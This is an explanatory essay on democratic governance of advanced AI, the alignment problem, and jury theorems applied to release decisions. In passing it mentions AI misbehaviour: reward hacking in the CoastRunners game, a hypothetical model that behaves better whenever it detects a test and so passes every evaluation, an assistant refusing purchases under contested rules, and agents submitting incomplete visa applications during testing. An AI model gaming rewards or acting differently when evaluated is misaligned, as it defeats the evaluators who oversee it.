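# Democratic governance of advanced AI and the unsolved alignment problem

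## What does it mean to govern AI democratically?

Democratic governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement in which the people affected by AI systems, or representatives answerable to them, hold real power over decisions about those systems. The classic alternative is expert rule, also called epistocracy or guardianship, which gives decisions to whoever seems most competent to make them. In practice, the company that builds a system usually decides. The few companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier developers, have no dependable way to make those models behave as intended, which is called the alignment problem. This problem bears on who should decide, because a decision about how a model should behave has little effect if nobody can make the model follow it.

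### The two parts of alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend for it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides this task in two. The technical part is making a system reliably follow the chosen aims and limits, and checking that it does. The normative part is deciding which aims and limits a system ought to have, and who may choose them.

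Choosing a good aim for an AI system and training the system to follow it are separate tasks, and either can fail while the other succeeds. Suppose a school buys a tutoring program that parents and teachers agree should help children work problems out for themselves. Its makers train it on children's ratings, and because children like answers they can copy, the program learns to hand out answers. The aim was sound, but the training failed to teach it. Now suppose an airline instructs its customer-service chatbot to talk passengers out of refunds they are legally owed, and the chatbot does so politely in every conversation. Better training would not fix this, because the chatbot already does what it was told and the fault is in the instruction.

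Gabriel illustrates technical failure with CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Developers trained an artificial agent to maximise its score, and it circled endlessly, scoring well but never finishing the race. He expects the problem to be harder with more powerful systems, partly because people would have to evaluate the work of something whose cognitive abilities may far exceed their own. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, whether or not this shows in tests.

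The public's claim to be heard is strongest on the normative part. Parents can vote on what a tutoring program is for, but getting the program to comply is a job for engineers. Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that these two jobs are fully separate, so that engineers could first learn to make systems obey and the public could supply the values afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. That resembles utilitarianism, the moral theory on which the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Rights, by contrast, rule out certain acts however much good would come of them, and Gabriel thinks it may be difficult to guarantee that a reward-maximising system respects them. If so, the choice of training method already narrows the values that a public could successfully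 ask for. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, calls the division convenient but warns that it obscures how the two parts interact.

People can also mistake a training technique for a democratic procedure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. In constitutional AI, developers train a model on a written list of principles. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that both techniques put values into a model without settling whose values they should be. Philosophers could write the list of principles, or everyone affected could. Paying thousands of people to rate answers does not make the process democratic, because the raters are a workforce rather than an electorate.

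Whom a system is aligned with also matters. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) defines the problem through the principal–agent framework of economics, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it. The airline's chatbot serves one principal, the airline, very well. The passengers were never its principals, and democratic governance would roughly mean giving them that standing.

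### Four things called "democratising AI"

Companies and researchers often speak of democratising AI without meaning democratic governance. *Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes four uses of the phrase. It can mean that more people can use AI systems, that more people can build and adapt them, or that more people share in the profits. It can also mean shared governance, where more people have influence over decisions about AI, including those about its use, development and profits. From here on, "democratic" refers only to shared governance.

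That is a minority usage in the technical literature. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on machine learning and language processing that claim to democratise something, and found that they mainly aimed to increase access and use, particularly for people without expertise. Of those papers, 59% did not state how democratisation would happen, and 75% did not state its purpose.

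These meanings can conflict. Seger and colleagues mention an AI tool for drug discovery that someone could also use to design toxins. Letting anyone download it would democratize both its use and its development. But if the public, having heard what the tool can do, wanted access restricted to licensed laboratories, respecting that wish would make governance more democratic and use less so. A developer who released the tool anyway would be deciding for the public, and could not easily recall the copies. Sharing profits can also conflict with democratic governance, because voters might halt a product whose earnings they would otherwise have shared.

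### The decisions at stake

For safety, shared governance comes down to a fairly short list of decisions:

- whether to train a particular model at all, and for what purpose;
- what goes into its model constitution, a written statement of how a model should behave, which developers use in training it (OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec);
- how much risk is acceptable, which a developer or regulator can express as a risk threshold, a level of danger fixed in advance at which nobody may train the model further or release it;
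- when to release a model, and to whom, given the results of evaluations, the tests of what it can do and how it behaves;
- when to halt training, or withdraw a model already in use;
- who investigates an incident, and whether the developer must report it.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, identify such decision points throughout the development of an AI system. The first is whether to build it at all, since in some settings the people affected may reject any use of AI. Later ones include how to collect data and which training objectives to set, which embed trade-offs between accuracy, safety, fairness and cost. They concede that some choices, such as a model's internal architecture, are too specialised for most people to make directly. But they argue that the public may still have preferences about the resulting properties, such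 as how far anyone can explain the system's outputs, and that regulators or civil society organisations could represent those preferences.

### How a public can decide

In an election, citizens choose representatives, who then decide about AI along with taxes, hospitals and everything else. This gives citizens broad but indirect influence at fixed intervals. In a referendum, voters decide a single question themselves, usually by accepting or rejecting a text someone else has drafted.

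A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen by lot to resemble the wider population. Its members hear evidence, deliberate, and make recommendations or decisions. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024), such a process needs to start with a remit, which sets the decision members have to make, and a population for them to represent. An outside organisation with experience of running assemblies often conducts the process.

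A survey is much cheaper. It records what a sample of people already think, without hearings or debate, and somebody else must turn the findings into a decision. In a stakeholder vote, the voters are people with a recognised interest, such as a product's users, a company's employees or delegates from affected groups, so the result depends heavily on who chooses the voters. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder, including the general public. They accept that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight at some stages, but want the weights to be decided democratically.

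A democratic procedure requires more than an invitation to take part. Ovadya and colleagues adopt a definition from the philosophical literature, on which participants must have a kind of equality at an essential stage of the decision. Voting, choosing by lot and deliberation can all meet this standard if organisers do them properly. In Steingrüber and Baum's deliberately silly counterexample, a knockout bowling tournament to settle an AI system's rules would meet the standard much less well, even if anybody could enter.

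Even when participants have an equal say, nobody may be required to act on what they decide. In a consultation, the authority asks for views, interprets the answers and remains free to ignore them. If the participants have binding power, their decision takes effect even if the authority dislikes it. Ovadya and colleagues' scale of Democracy Levels includes steps between the two. One example of consultation is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI that President Trump announced in October 2026. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026) reports that it will reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies. None of these groups gains a vote or a veto. If Congress had put the same questions to a binding referendum, the president would have had to accept the result.

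Even an assembly with binding power can achieve only what is feasible. It could require a developer to forbid its model to deceive users, but the assembly has authority only over the developer. Whether the model then stops deceiving users is a technical matter.

### Democratic is not the same as decentralised

Spreading control of AI among many hands does not by itself make that control democratic, though discussions of AI often treat the two as the same. The Carnegie Council (2024), an American ethics institute, lists moving control away from large technology companies among the subgoals of democratic governance. Seger and colleagues quote Emad Mostaque, the founder of the AI company Stability AI, who objected to control by a "centralised, unelected" body, as though being centralised and being unelected were the same fault. Control is centralised when one body, such as a company, a state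 or an international project, decides for all, and decentralised when several bodies can each decide and act without the others' consent. Either kind of control can be accountable or unaccountable to the people affected.

An act of Congress that let the federal government halt any dangerous model would be democratic, because voters can remove the lawmakers, and centralised, because one rule would cover every American developer. State laws are also democratic, but they are decentralised. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 about AI transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which each state's elected legislature passed separately.

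Mostaque feared control that is undemocratic and centralised. The extreme case would be one company holding the only advanced model, with its directors setting the rules for everyone. On a smaller scale, Anthropic alone chose which organisations could use Mythos, its model for cybersecurity work, until the summer of 2026. Publishing a model for anyone to download is also undemocratic, but decentralised. Each person who downloads it can alter and run it as they please, and nobody else has a say, including the people it might harm.

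### Who decides in late 2026

In most cases, developers decide how advanced AI is built. Bachmann and colleagues write that a small number of people make the consequential design choices centrally, and recent events in the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, largely support this. Anthropic and OpenAI each write their own model constitution. They also decide when to pause development, and Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, describes the recent pauses at both companies as voluntary. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. In the same announcement, he urged lawmakers to empower the government to halt development temporarily, which suggests he doesn't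 think it already has clear authority to do so.

The main federal instrument on acceptable risk is a promise by six companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. An elected government brokered the one-page accord, which commits the companies to internal controls and to outside audits by auditors they choose themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), stresses that the accord is voluntary and notes that the president himself called it "self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and will aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027.

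It is less clear who controls the release of models. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before the public could use them. A month later, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary as an open question. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official denied that it approves companies' releases, according to a reprint of the CNBC story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). If the sources are right, control over access has become more centralised, but less clearly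 more democratic. Voters can remove a president, but they can hardly hold officials to account for decisions those officials deny making.

Responsibility for AI incidents is still under discussion. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, says in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) that after Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, the government told the company to help the affected organizations patch their systems. His task force is considering whether to require developers to report such incidents, and must give the president its recommendations by early February 2027.

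## Why should the public have a say in how AI is aligned?

Some people who want public control of AI expect the public to decide better than experts would. Others hold that experts have no right to decide for everyone, even if they would decide well. Both arguments are much older than AI. The political theorist Robert Dahl applied them to nuclear weapons in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985).

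### Dahl on nuclear guardians

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from the book, Dahl (1985) starts with the case for guardians, rulers whose superior knowledge and character would entitle them to govern. Guardians would need to know what is good for the community (moral understanding) and how to bring it about (instrumental knowledge), and they would need the will to pursue that good rather than their own (virtue). Plato proposed such rulers in the *Republic*, and Dahl finds similar ideas in Confucius and in Lenin's theory of the party. Many corrupt regimes have used the idea as an excuse, but Dahl doesn't think this refutes it, because democratic ideas would also look inadequate under such a harsh test. Guardianship seems especially well suited to nuclear weapons policy, because few policies are as complex and none could harm more people.

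Dahl replies that the hardest nuclear decisions are partly moral. He discusses five: whether anything could justify nuclear war, whether a state may threaten nuclear war to prevent it, when to use the weapons, if ever, what to aim them at, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. A strategist can establish that the main Soviet command centre is Moscow, but it is a moral question whether anyone may destroy a city to reach it. Dahl sees no reason to think that strategists are especially good at answering that question, and their training may even dull their moral sense.

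Deciding which risks to take also requires a value judgment. Dahl imagines two nuclear strategies. One is more likely to prevent war, but if war came, virtually every American would die. The other is less likely to prevent war, but only about a quarter would die. Suppose the chance of war is 10% under the first strategy and 40% under the second. Expected deaths are then about a tenth of the population under both, and the choice depends on how much worse it is to lose a whole country than a quarter of one. Dahl says such a choice has no expert answer. Setting a risk threshold for AI raises the same problem. Evaluations might one day show that a model has a one in a thousand chance of helping somebody start an epidemic, but not whether its medical benefits make that chance worth taking.

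Experts also make ordinary errors of judgement about risk. Dahl cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a flu that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so on average it also saves 200. Most people choose the certain rescue, but when they read the same options described in different words, most choose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones. This counts against the experts' claim to superior judgement, although the public makes the same error.

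A defender of guardianship could answer that nuclear strategists are the wrong guardians, and that a society should train people in ethics as well as engineering. Dahl doubts that any single discipline combines the two. He proposes testing a candidate by asking for his policies in a dozen fields and letting specialists in each field examine the answers. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that moral philosophers, at least, should reach sound moral conclusions more often than other people, because they know the arguments and have time to think. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, point out that philosophers disagree about particular cases, about general principles and about what morality is. A biopsy can settle a disagreement between two dermatologists about a mole, but nobody has a comparable test for moral judgements. Even if moral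 experts exist, it is therefore hard to tell who they are.

This shows only that experts have no special claim to settle moral questions, not that the public judges them better. Dahl needs a further premise to justify democracy, which seems to be equality. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival* quotes a commentator who credits him with the view that leaving decisions to officials conflicts with the principle of equality.

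Dahl's argument also applies only to guardians who hold power permanently. He distinguishes delegating authority, which the people can take back, from giving it up permanently, which leaves them no remedy except revolution. He could therefore accept an expert AI regulator that a legislature could overrule or abolish. Frontier developers are harder to classify, because the public never delegated these decisions to them, although legislatures could still take the decisions away.

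His argument that a self-governing people will make mistakes and learn from them applies poorly to catastrophic risk. It is a good reason to let voters choose a tax system, because they can repeal a bad tax. But a misaligned model that caused a catastrophe might leave nobody able to learn from it.

### The gap that moral uncertainty leaves

Steingrüber and Baum start from the fact that nobody can prove that a rule for AI systems is correct. Such a proof would justify the rule without a vote. Reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter and how much weight each deserves. They also disagree about whether such questions have right answers, whether the same answers hold for everyone, and how to find them. An AI system has to take account of law and manners as well as morality. Taking food from a supermarket's bin may be morally fine but illegal, and people disagree about which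 consideration should take priority.

Developers who impose a contested rule through an AI system cannot defend it by showing that it is true. Steingrüber and Baum call this a justificatory gap. A democratic procedure is meant to justify the rule politically instead, by giving the people it affects a say in making it. Similarly, in an election, people who voted for the losing candidate have a reason to accept the winner even if they think the voters chose badly.

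The gap would matter less if public control produced better results, a possibility that Steingrüber and Baum consider. People may know their own interests better than experts do, and experts may have biases that harm groups unlike themselves. But anyone who argues this way has to estimate how large the experts' biases are and show that a public process would avoid them. They also have to explain cases such as Brexit, where critics say that people voted against their own interests. The related claim that large groups judge more accurately than small ones assumes that there is a correct answer, which is also in doubt.

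### Does a refusal to buy meat coerce anyone?

Steingrüber and Baum think it more promising to argue that rules set by experts would coerce people. Suppose your AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its rules forbid it. You don't share the moral view behind those rules, but it now limits what you can do. The assistant gives you no orders, so they treat this as a problem of coercion rather than of authority. If anyone is coercing you, it is the people who set the rules, with the assistant as their instrument. To get from here to public control, a defender of it must establish four claims:

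1. the people who set an AI system's rules can coerce its users through them;
2. this coercion would be unjustified;
3. a democratic procedure could justify it;
4. experts have no way of their own to prevent or justify it.

Whether the assistant coerces you depends on your alternatives. If you can easily use another assistant or walk to the butcher's, it coerces you no more than a vegan supermarket does. If shops accepted orders only through that assistant, you would have to follow its rules or go without. Steingrüber and Baum compare this to an abusive partner who controls somebody's bank account. The argument therefore applies better to a bank's loan model, which applicants cannot choose, than to a chatbot, which people can stop using if they dislike its opinions.

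The claim that such coercion is unjustified assumes that coercion is wrong unless somebody can justify it, and that moral uncertainty removes the obvious justification. These assumptions are in tension, since a person who is unsure about morality has to explain why she is so sure that unjustified coercion is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that she could be confident of a few moral claims and doubt most others, which seems a fair answer.

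Experts may still have a less obvious justification in "maximise expected choiceworthiness", a rule for acting under moral uncertainty that the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend. Under this rule, a person assigns each moral view a probability and chooses the action with the best weighted score. Suppose the assistant's designers think there is a 20% chance that buying meat is seriously wrong, which they score at −100, and an 80% chance that it is harmless, in which case refusing to buy it is a nuisance that they score at −10. Every other outcome scores zero. Buying the meat then has an expected score of −20 and refusing has −8, so the assistant should refuse, even though its designers think buying meat is probably harmless. If they had scored the wrong at −30, buying would score −6 and the assistant should buy the meat. Steingrüber and Baum note that this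 kind of justification is only as strong as the case for the rule itself. It also depends on the probabilities and scores, which customers who object to the refusal will probably dispute.

Settling the matter by vote also needs justifying. Before anyone can vote on the meat rule, somebody has to decide who may vote and whether their votes count equally. These are moral choices, and some of the people affected may reasonably reject them. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. They add that people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to regulate an AI system. Someone would then have to add further rules, and the threat of coercion would return.

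The bootstrapping problem applies to experts too, because somebody has to choose them. Schuster and Kilov take a partial answer from the philosopher John Rawls. They think it plausible that everyone has good reason to accept the basic structure of a democratic society, whatever else they disagree about. If so, an elected legislature starts with a justification that neither a developer's ethics panel nor an online poll designed by the developer has.

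Finally, experts may be able to prevent the coercion without any vote. If several assistants with different rules are always available, people who want to buy meat can use one that allows it. This is a large part of why Steingrüber and Baum favour a mix of expert judgement and public input in at least some settings, along with safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems that all share the same values. But somebody has to keep the alternatives available, and moral philosophers cannot. A competition authority could, using powers it gets from a legislature.

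### Fairness to the people a system affects

An AI system's behaviour also affects people who don't use it. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise two popular accounts of what AI systems should align with: human intentions, and the ideal of being helpful, honest and harmless. They consider both incomplete because neither gives enough guidance when a system deals with several parties. If a landlord's AI assistant answers a tenant's complaint about damp, an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle how much it should concede. Gabriel and Keeling also think both accounts overlook the need to justify a system's behaviour to everyone it influences. They propose that AI systems should follow principles produced by fair processes. This develops Gabriel's earlier view that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection,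 rather than to discover the true ones.

One candidate for a fair process is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants behind the veil were more likely than those who knew their position to choose principles that prioritised the worst-off, and to endorse such principles on reflection. The researchers attribute the difference to greater concern for fairness, not to political orientation or attitudes to risk.

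This is some evidence that a procedure can reduce the influence of self-interest. But a developer could run the same exercise, adopt the results and keep all its power, so a fair process need not be democratic. The veil also assumes a particular idea of fairness, which raises the bootstrapping problem again. A defender of democratic governance could reply that the people affected need some power of their own, because otherwise they cannot make a developer repeat an unfair process or accept results it dislikes.

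### From a vote to a model's behaviour

According to Schuster and Kilov, people who disagree with an AI system's decision could still have a reason to accept it if the system is probably right, which is why patients defer to surgeons, or if a legitimate procedure produced the decision. They argue that the main training techniques provide neither reason. A facial recognition system can learn from clear photographs and then identify blurred ones, and its makers can check the answers against known identities. But a system that learns from people's moral judgements may copy their shared prejudices, and nobody has an independent set of correct answers to check it against.

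They also don't accept that collecting judgements from the public amounts to a vote. They give the example of whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on the waiting list for an organ. In a referendum, people can debate a proposed policy and know what their votes will do. If developers instead train a model on thousands of people's judgements about individual transplant cases, the contributors don't know which policy the model will learn, and may be unable to work it out even afterwards.

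Steingrüber and Baum draw on their distinction between training techniques and democratic procedures to reply that the public could hold a proper vote before training began. That answers part of the argument, but Schuster and Kilov also consider a case in which the public does deliberate and vote. They imagine an AI system that advises judges on sentencing. Citizens choose its principles and even its training examples, and one of the principles puts the common good before individual preferences or rights. After training, the system recommends long prison terms for minor drug offences. Nobody who voted could have foreseen this, and nobody can fully explain it. The citizens had legitimate authority to choose the principles, but they did not control how training turned those principles into behaviour.

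Something similar happens with ordinary laws, whose effects legislators often fail to foresee. People still accept many decisions by officials they didn't elect. Schuster and Kilov think this is because the officials are under indirect democratic oversight and can give reasonable justifications that other people can challenge. A public health official who restricts smoking, for example, can cite the dangers of second-hand smoke. Schuster and Kilov want AI systems to meet the same two conditions. Legislatures could provide the oversight, but meeting the second condition is partly a technical problem, because the reasons a system gives must be the ones that actually produced its decision. Developers cannot yet reliably distinguish those reasons from a respectable explanation the system invented afterwards.

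### Himmelreich's objections

Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) opposes the demand that more people have a larger role in more decisions about AI. He argues that nothing about AI creates a need for this kind of legitimation. That seems right for many products, since a company hardly needs a public mandate to choose its chatbot's tone. His argument is less convincing for systems that allocate organs or loans across a society. Schuster and Kilov argue that AI used at this scale amounts to a form of governance and must meet the standards people apply to governments.

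Himmelreich also considers wider participation redundant because it overlaps with existing institutions. The amount of overlap depends on what those institutions do. A binding public decision would duplicate very little in the United States, where the White House accord is voluntary. The objection would be stronger in a country whose legislature had already given a regulator power over these risks.

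Himmelreich's objection that participation consumes resources, and that this leads to injustices of its own, is harder to dismiss. Schuster and Kilov also worry that it could place a heavy burden on citizens. A citizens' assembly reduces the burden by asking a small group to do the work, but its members still need time, evidence and usually pay. Himmelreich also argues that participation is morally short-sighted and makes the public overlook things. Voters might concentrate on harms they have already encountered and neglect dangers that only specialists have studied. Hearings with experts might help, though they also give influence to whoever chooses the experts.

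He also argues that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it. A group harmed by a biased hiring system may gain more from enforceable rights than from an invitation to a workshop. This objection is weaker against people worried about catastrophic risk, because their complaint is that a developer is risking their lives without their consent.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they regard as plausible but mistaken. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, and warn only against rejecting it too early. Himmelreich doesn't reject democracy either. He wants to make the administrative and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions more democratic, which is close to what Schuster and Kilov propose. Both positions favour accountable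 institutions over asking everyone to take part in every decision.

### People who never used the system

The meat example concerns a user who dislikes what her assistant will do for her, whereas a catastrophic failure would also harm people who had never used the system. If a misaligned model shut down a region's electricity supply, hospital patients there could die. Being free to choose a different model would not have protected them. Steingrüber and Baum do not draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow from their reasoning. Alternatives prevent coercion because a user can leave one system for another, but a bystander cannot escape the effects of a system she doesn't use. A market of differently aligned assistants would protect the person who wants to buy meat, though it might expose bystanders to more sources of danger.

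Someone who agrees with every word of a developer's model constitution can still object to the risk that the model won't follow it. That doesn't mean the public should vote on each release. People who live near a chemical plant rarely vote on its safety valves, but they can vote for the legislators who decide how strictly to regulate the plant.

That remedy works only for people who can vote in the country where the AI is developed. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, an article on nuclear weapons and democracy, argues that no single state can govern such weapons democratically, because their use would affect people beyond its borders who have no say in the decision. An AI catastrophe that crossed borders would raise the same problem. Americans could vote on how much risk American developers may take, but people in Nigeria would face much of the same danger without a vote.

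## When does a large group judge a risk better than a few experts?

People can have a right to share in a decision and still decide badly. Whether a model is safe to release is partly a question of fact, so a group that votes on it can be right or wrong. Mathematical results called jury theorems describe how the size of a group affects its chance of being right. The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the first one in 1785.

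Jury theorems apply only to questions that have a correct answer, so "safe" needs a definite meaning, such as that the model will not contribute to any deaths in its first year. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, an ambiguous question has an ambiguous standard of correctness. Two voters who understood "safe" differently could cast opposite votes and both be right.

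### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on whether a model is safe. Condorcet's theorem assumes that each of them has the same probability p of being right. It also assumes that their judgements are independent, so that learning that one voter is right tells you nothing about the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

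Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every k that makes a majority. If three voters are each right 55% of the time, all three are right 16.6% of the time and exactly two are right 40.8% of the time, so the majority is right about 57% of the time.

If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 voters about 99.9%. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters lowers the majority's chance of being right. At 45% each, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 16% of the time.

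If nine independent experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, which beats the 101 voters. It would take roughly 165 voters at 55% to match them, and a larger electorate would do better still. But this does little to favour the public, because, as Steingrüber and Baum point out, supporters of expert rule can use the theorem too, by enlarging the panel of experts.

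Letting both groups vote together does not always improve accuracy. Adding weaker judges lowers the members' average accuracy, though it also gives individual errors more chance to cancel out. If ten voters at 55% join the nine experts, the majority's accuracy falls from 90% to about 86%. It takes about 92 such voters to bring it back to 90%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar effect among AI forecasting programs that competed against professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below. These results come from programs rather than people, but they show how much weak members can lower a group's performance.

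An organiser who knew which voters were the best judges could give their votes more weight. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others, but he rejects expert rule because nobody can identify the better judges beyond reasonable doubt. Anyone left out could fairly object to being ruled by experts chosen by guesswork.

Voters can also become better judges. If hearings raised each member of a 101-person citizens' assembly from a 45% to a 55% chance of being right, the chance that the majority was right would rise from 16% to 84%, provided members' judgements stayed independent. But deliberation makes judgements less independent, because people share the same evidence and arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation should improve judgement in most cases, but it can also spread misleading evidence or give a bad opinion leader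 an audience.

### When everyone relies on the same test

A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't make their judgements independent. If they all read the same report, a mistake in the report can mislead all of them. This is likely to happen in a vote on releasing a model, since few people outside the developer would have any evidence except the published evaluations.

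Suppose all the voters rely on one test, which misleads them in 30% of cases. Each voter has a 65% chance of being right when the test is sound and a 35% chance when it misleads, so each is right 56% of the time overall. For 101 independent voters with 56% accuracy, Condorcet's formula gives the majority an accuracy of about 89%. But because these voters share a test, their majority is nearly always right when the test is sound and nearly always wrong when it misleads. The majority is therefore right only about 70% of the time, and would be even with a million voters.

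The same limit applies to experts. Suppose nine specialists interpret the test much more skilfully, so that each is right 90% of the time when the test is sound, but only 10% of the time when it misleads. Their majority verdict is also right about 70% of the time.

A small panel can do somewhat better if its members often notice that a test has gone wrong. If each of the nine had a 45% chance of recognising a misleading result, the panel would be right about 81% of the time. Adding more experts of the same kind would then lower its accuracy towards 70%, because the members who were fooled would more reliably form a majority. To avoid this 70% limit, most of the judges would need a better than even chance of spotting the problem.

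Adding evidence therefore helps more than adding voters. If three tests each mislead in 30% of cases, independently of one another, the majority of the tests is right about 78% of the time. With nine such tests, this rises to 90%. But it is hard to make the tests independent. In the encyclopedia's example, several doctors test the same patient for a virus, and something about the patient's body could spoil every test. Similarly, a model that behaved better whenever it detected a test could pass all nine.

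### How sure is sure enough?

So far, the voters have been deciding whether a model is more likely safe than not. That is the wrong question if releasing a dangerous model would do far more harm than withholding a safe one.

Let B be the benefit of releasing the model if it is safe and L the loss if it is unsafe, and suppose that withholding it brings neither. The expected value of release is P(safe) × B − (1 − P(safe)) × L. Release is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means

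$$P(\text{safe})>\frac{L}{L+B}$$

If L and B are equal, the threshold is one half, and "more likely safe than not" is the right test. If the loss would be 99 times the benefit (L = 99B), the model must be more than 99% likely to be safe. Suppose it is 95% likely to be safe. Every voter could correctly judge that it is probably safe and vote to release it. Yet the expected value of release would be 0.95B − 0.05 × 99B = −4B, a loss of four times the benefit.

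Withholding a model can also do harm, for instance to patients who miss out on a drug it would have helped find. This lowers the threshold, but only slightly when L is large. If the harm from withholding the model equaled B, the threshold in this example would fall from 99% to 98%.

A high threshold also requires a larger majority. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone votes, and nine independent experts each have a 70% chance of being right in either case. After a 5–4 vote for safety, the model is only 70% likely to be safe. A 7–2 vote raises this to 98.6%, which is still too low if L = 99B, and an 8–1 vote raises it to 99.7%. With 101 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time, at least 62 would have to vote "safe" to meet the same threshold. If everyone relies on the same test, and it misleads in 30% of cases, even a unanimous vote of the nine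 experts leaves the model only about 70% likely to be safe.

Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. If 95 models in every 100 are safe, someone who approves all of them is right 95% of the time but misses every dangerous one. For this reason, a common modern version of Condorcet's theorem requires judges to be right more often than wrong in each situation separately, which in a criminal trial means both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. For AI, judges would have to recognise more than half of the dangerous models, which may be hard if such models are rare and fail in new ways.

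Evidence about the model is relevant to P(safe), but the ratio of L to B is largely a value judgement of the kind that Dahl thought had no expert answer. A group could therefore be well suited to setting the threshold but poorly suited to judging whether a particular model meets it.

### Landemore's argument from diversity

Landemore (2013), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, considers people who solve a problem together, whereas Condorcet's voters need never speak to each other. She argues that, other things being equal, a more inclusive group reaches better answers because of its cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people see a problem and look for solutions. Choosing representatives by lot would therefore, she argues, work better than electing them. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) quotes a stronger claim from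 her book *Democratic Reason*, that a democratic procedure is likely to decide better than any undemocratic one, including a council of experts.

She imagines three French deputies choosing a city for a pilot programme, where each city has a true value out of ten. One suggests Marseille (7), because he assumes the programme needs a big city. Another prefers Paris (8). The third objects that Paris is expensive and proposes Grenoble (9), a medium-sized city. This reminds the first deputy of Caen (10). Three people who all thought like the first deputy might never have found a better city than Marseille.

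The argument draws on a computer simulation and a theorem in Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In the simulation, 2,000 points on a circle have random values between 0 and 100, and simple programs called agents search for the highest. Each agent has three step lengths and moves whenever a step takes it to a higher value. When it gets stuck, the next agent continues from there. With steps of up to 12 points, ten agents chosen at random reached an average value of 94.53, while the ten best individual agents reached 92.56. The best agents tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck at the same points.

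In this simulation, the randomly chosen agents were almost as able as the best ones. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best agent scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3. The gap between an AI safety researcher and a randomly chosen adult may be much wider.

Their theorem generalises the result to cases where no agent ever makes a solution worse, but none can always find the best one. Whenever the group has not yet reached the best solution, some available agent must be able to improve on the current one. One agent must also be better on average than all the others. Under these conditions, a sufficiently large random group will outperform a group of the same size made up of the best individuals from a larger pool.

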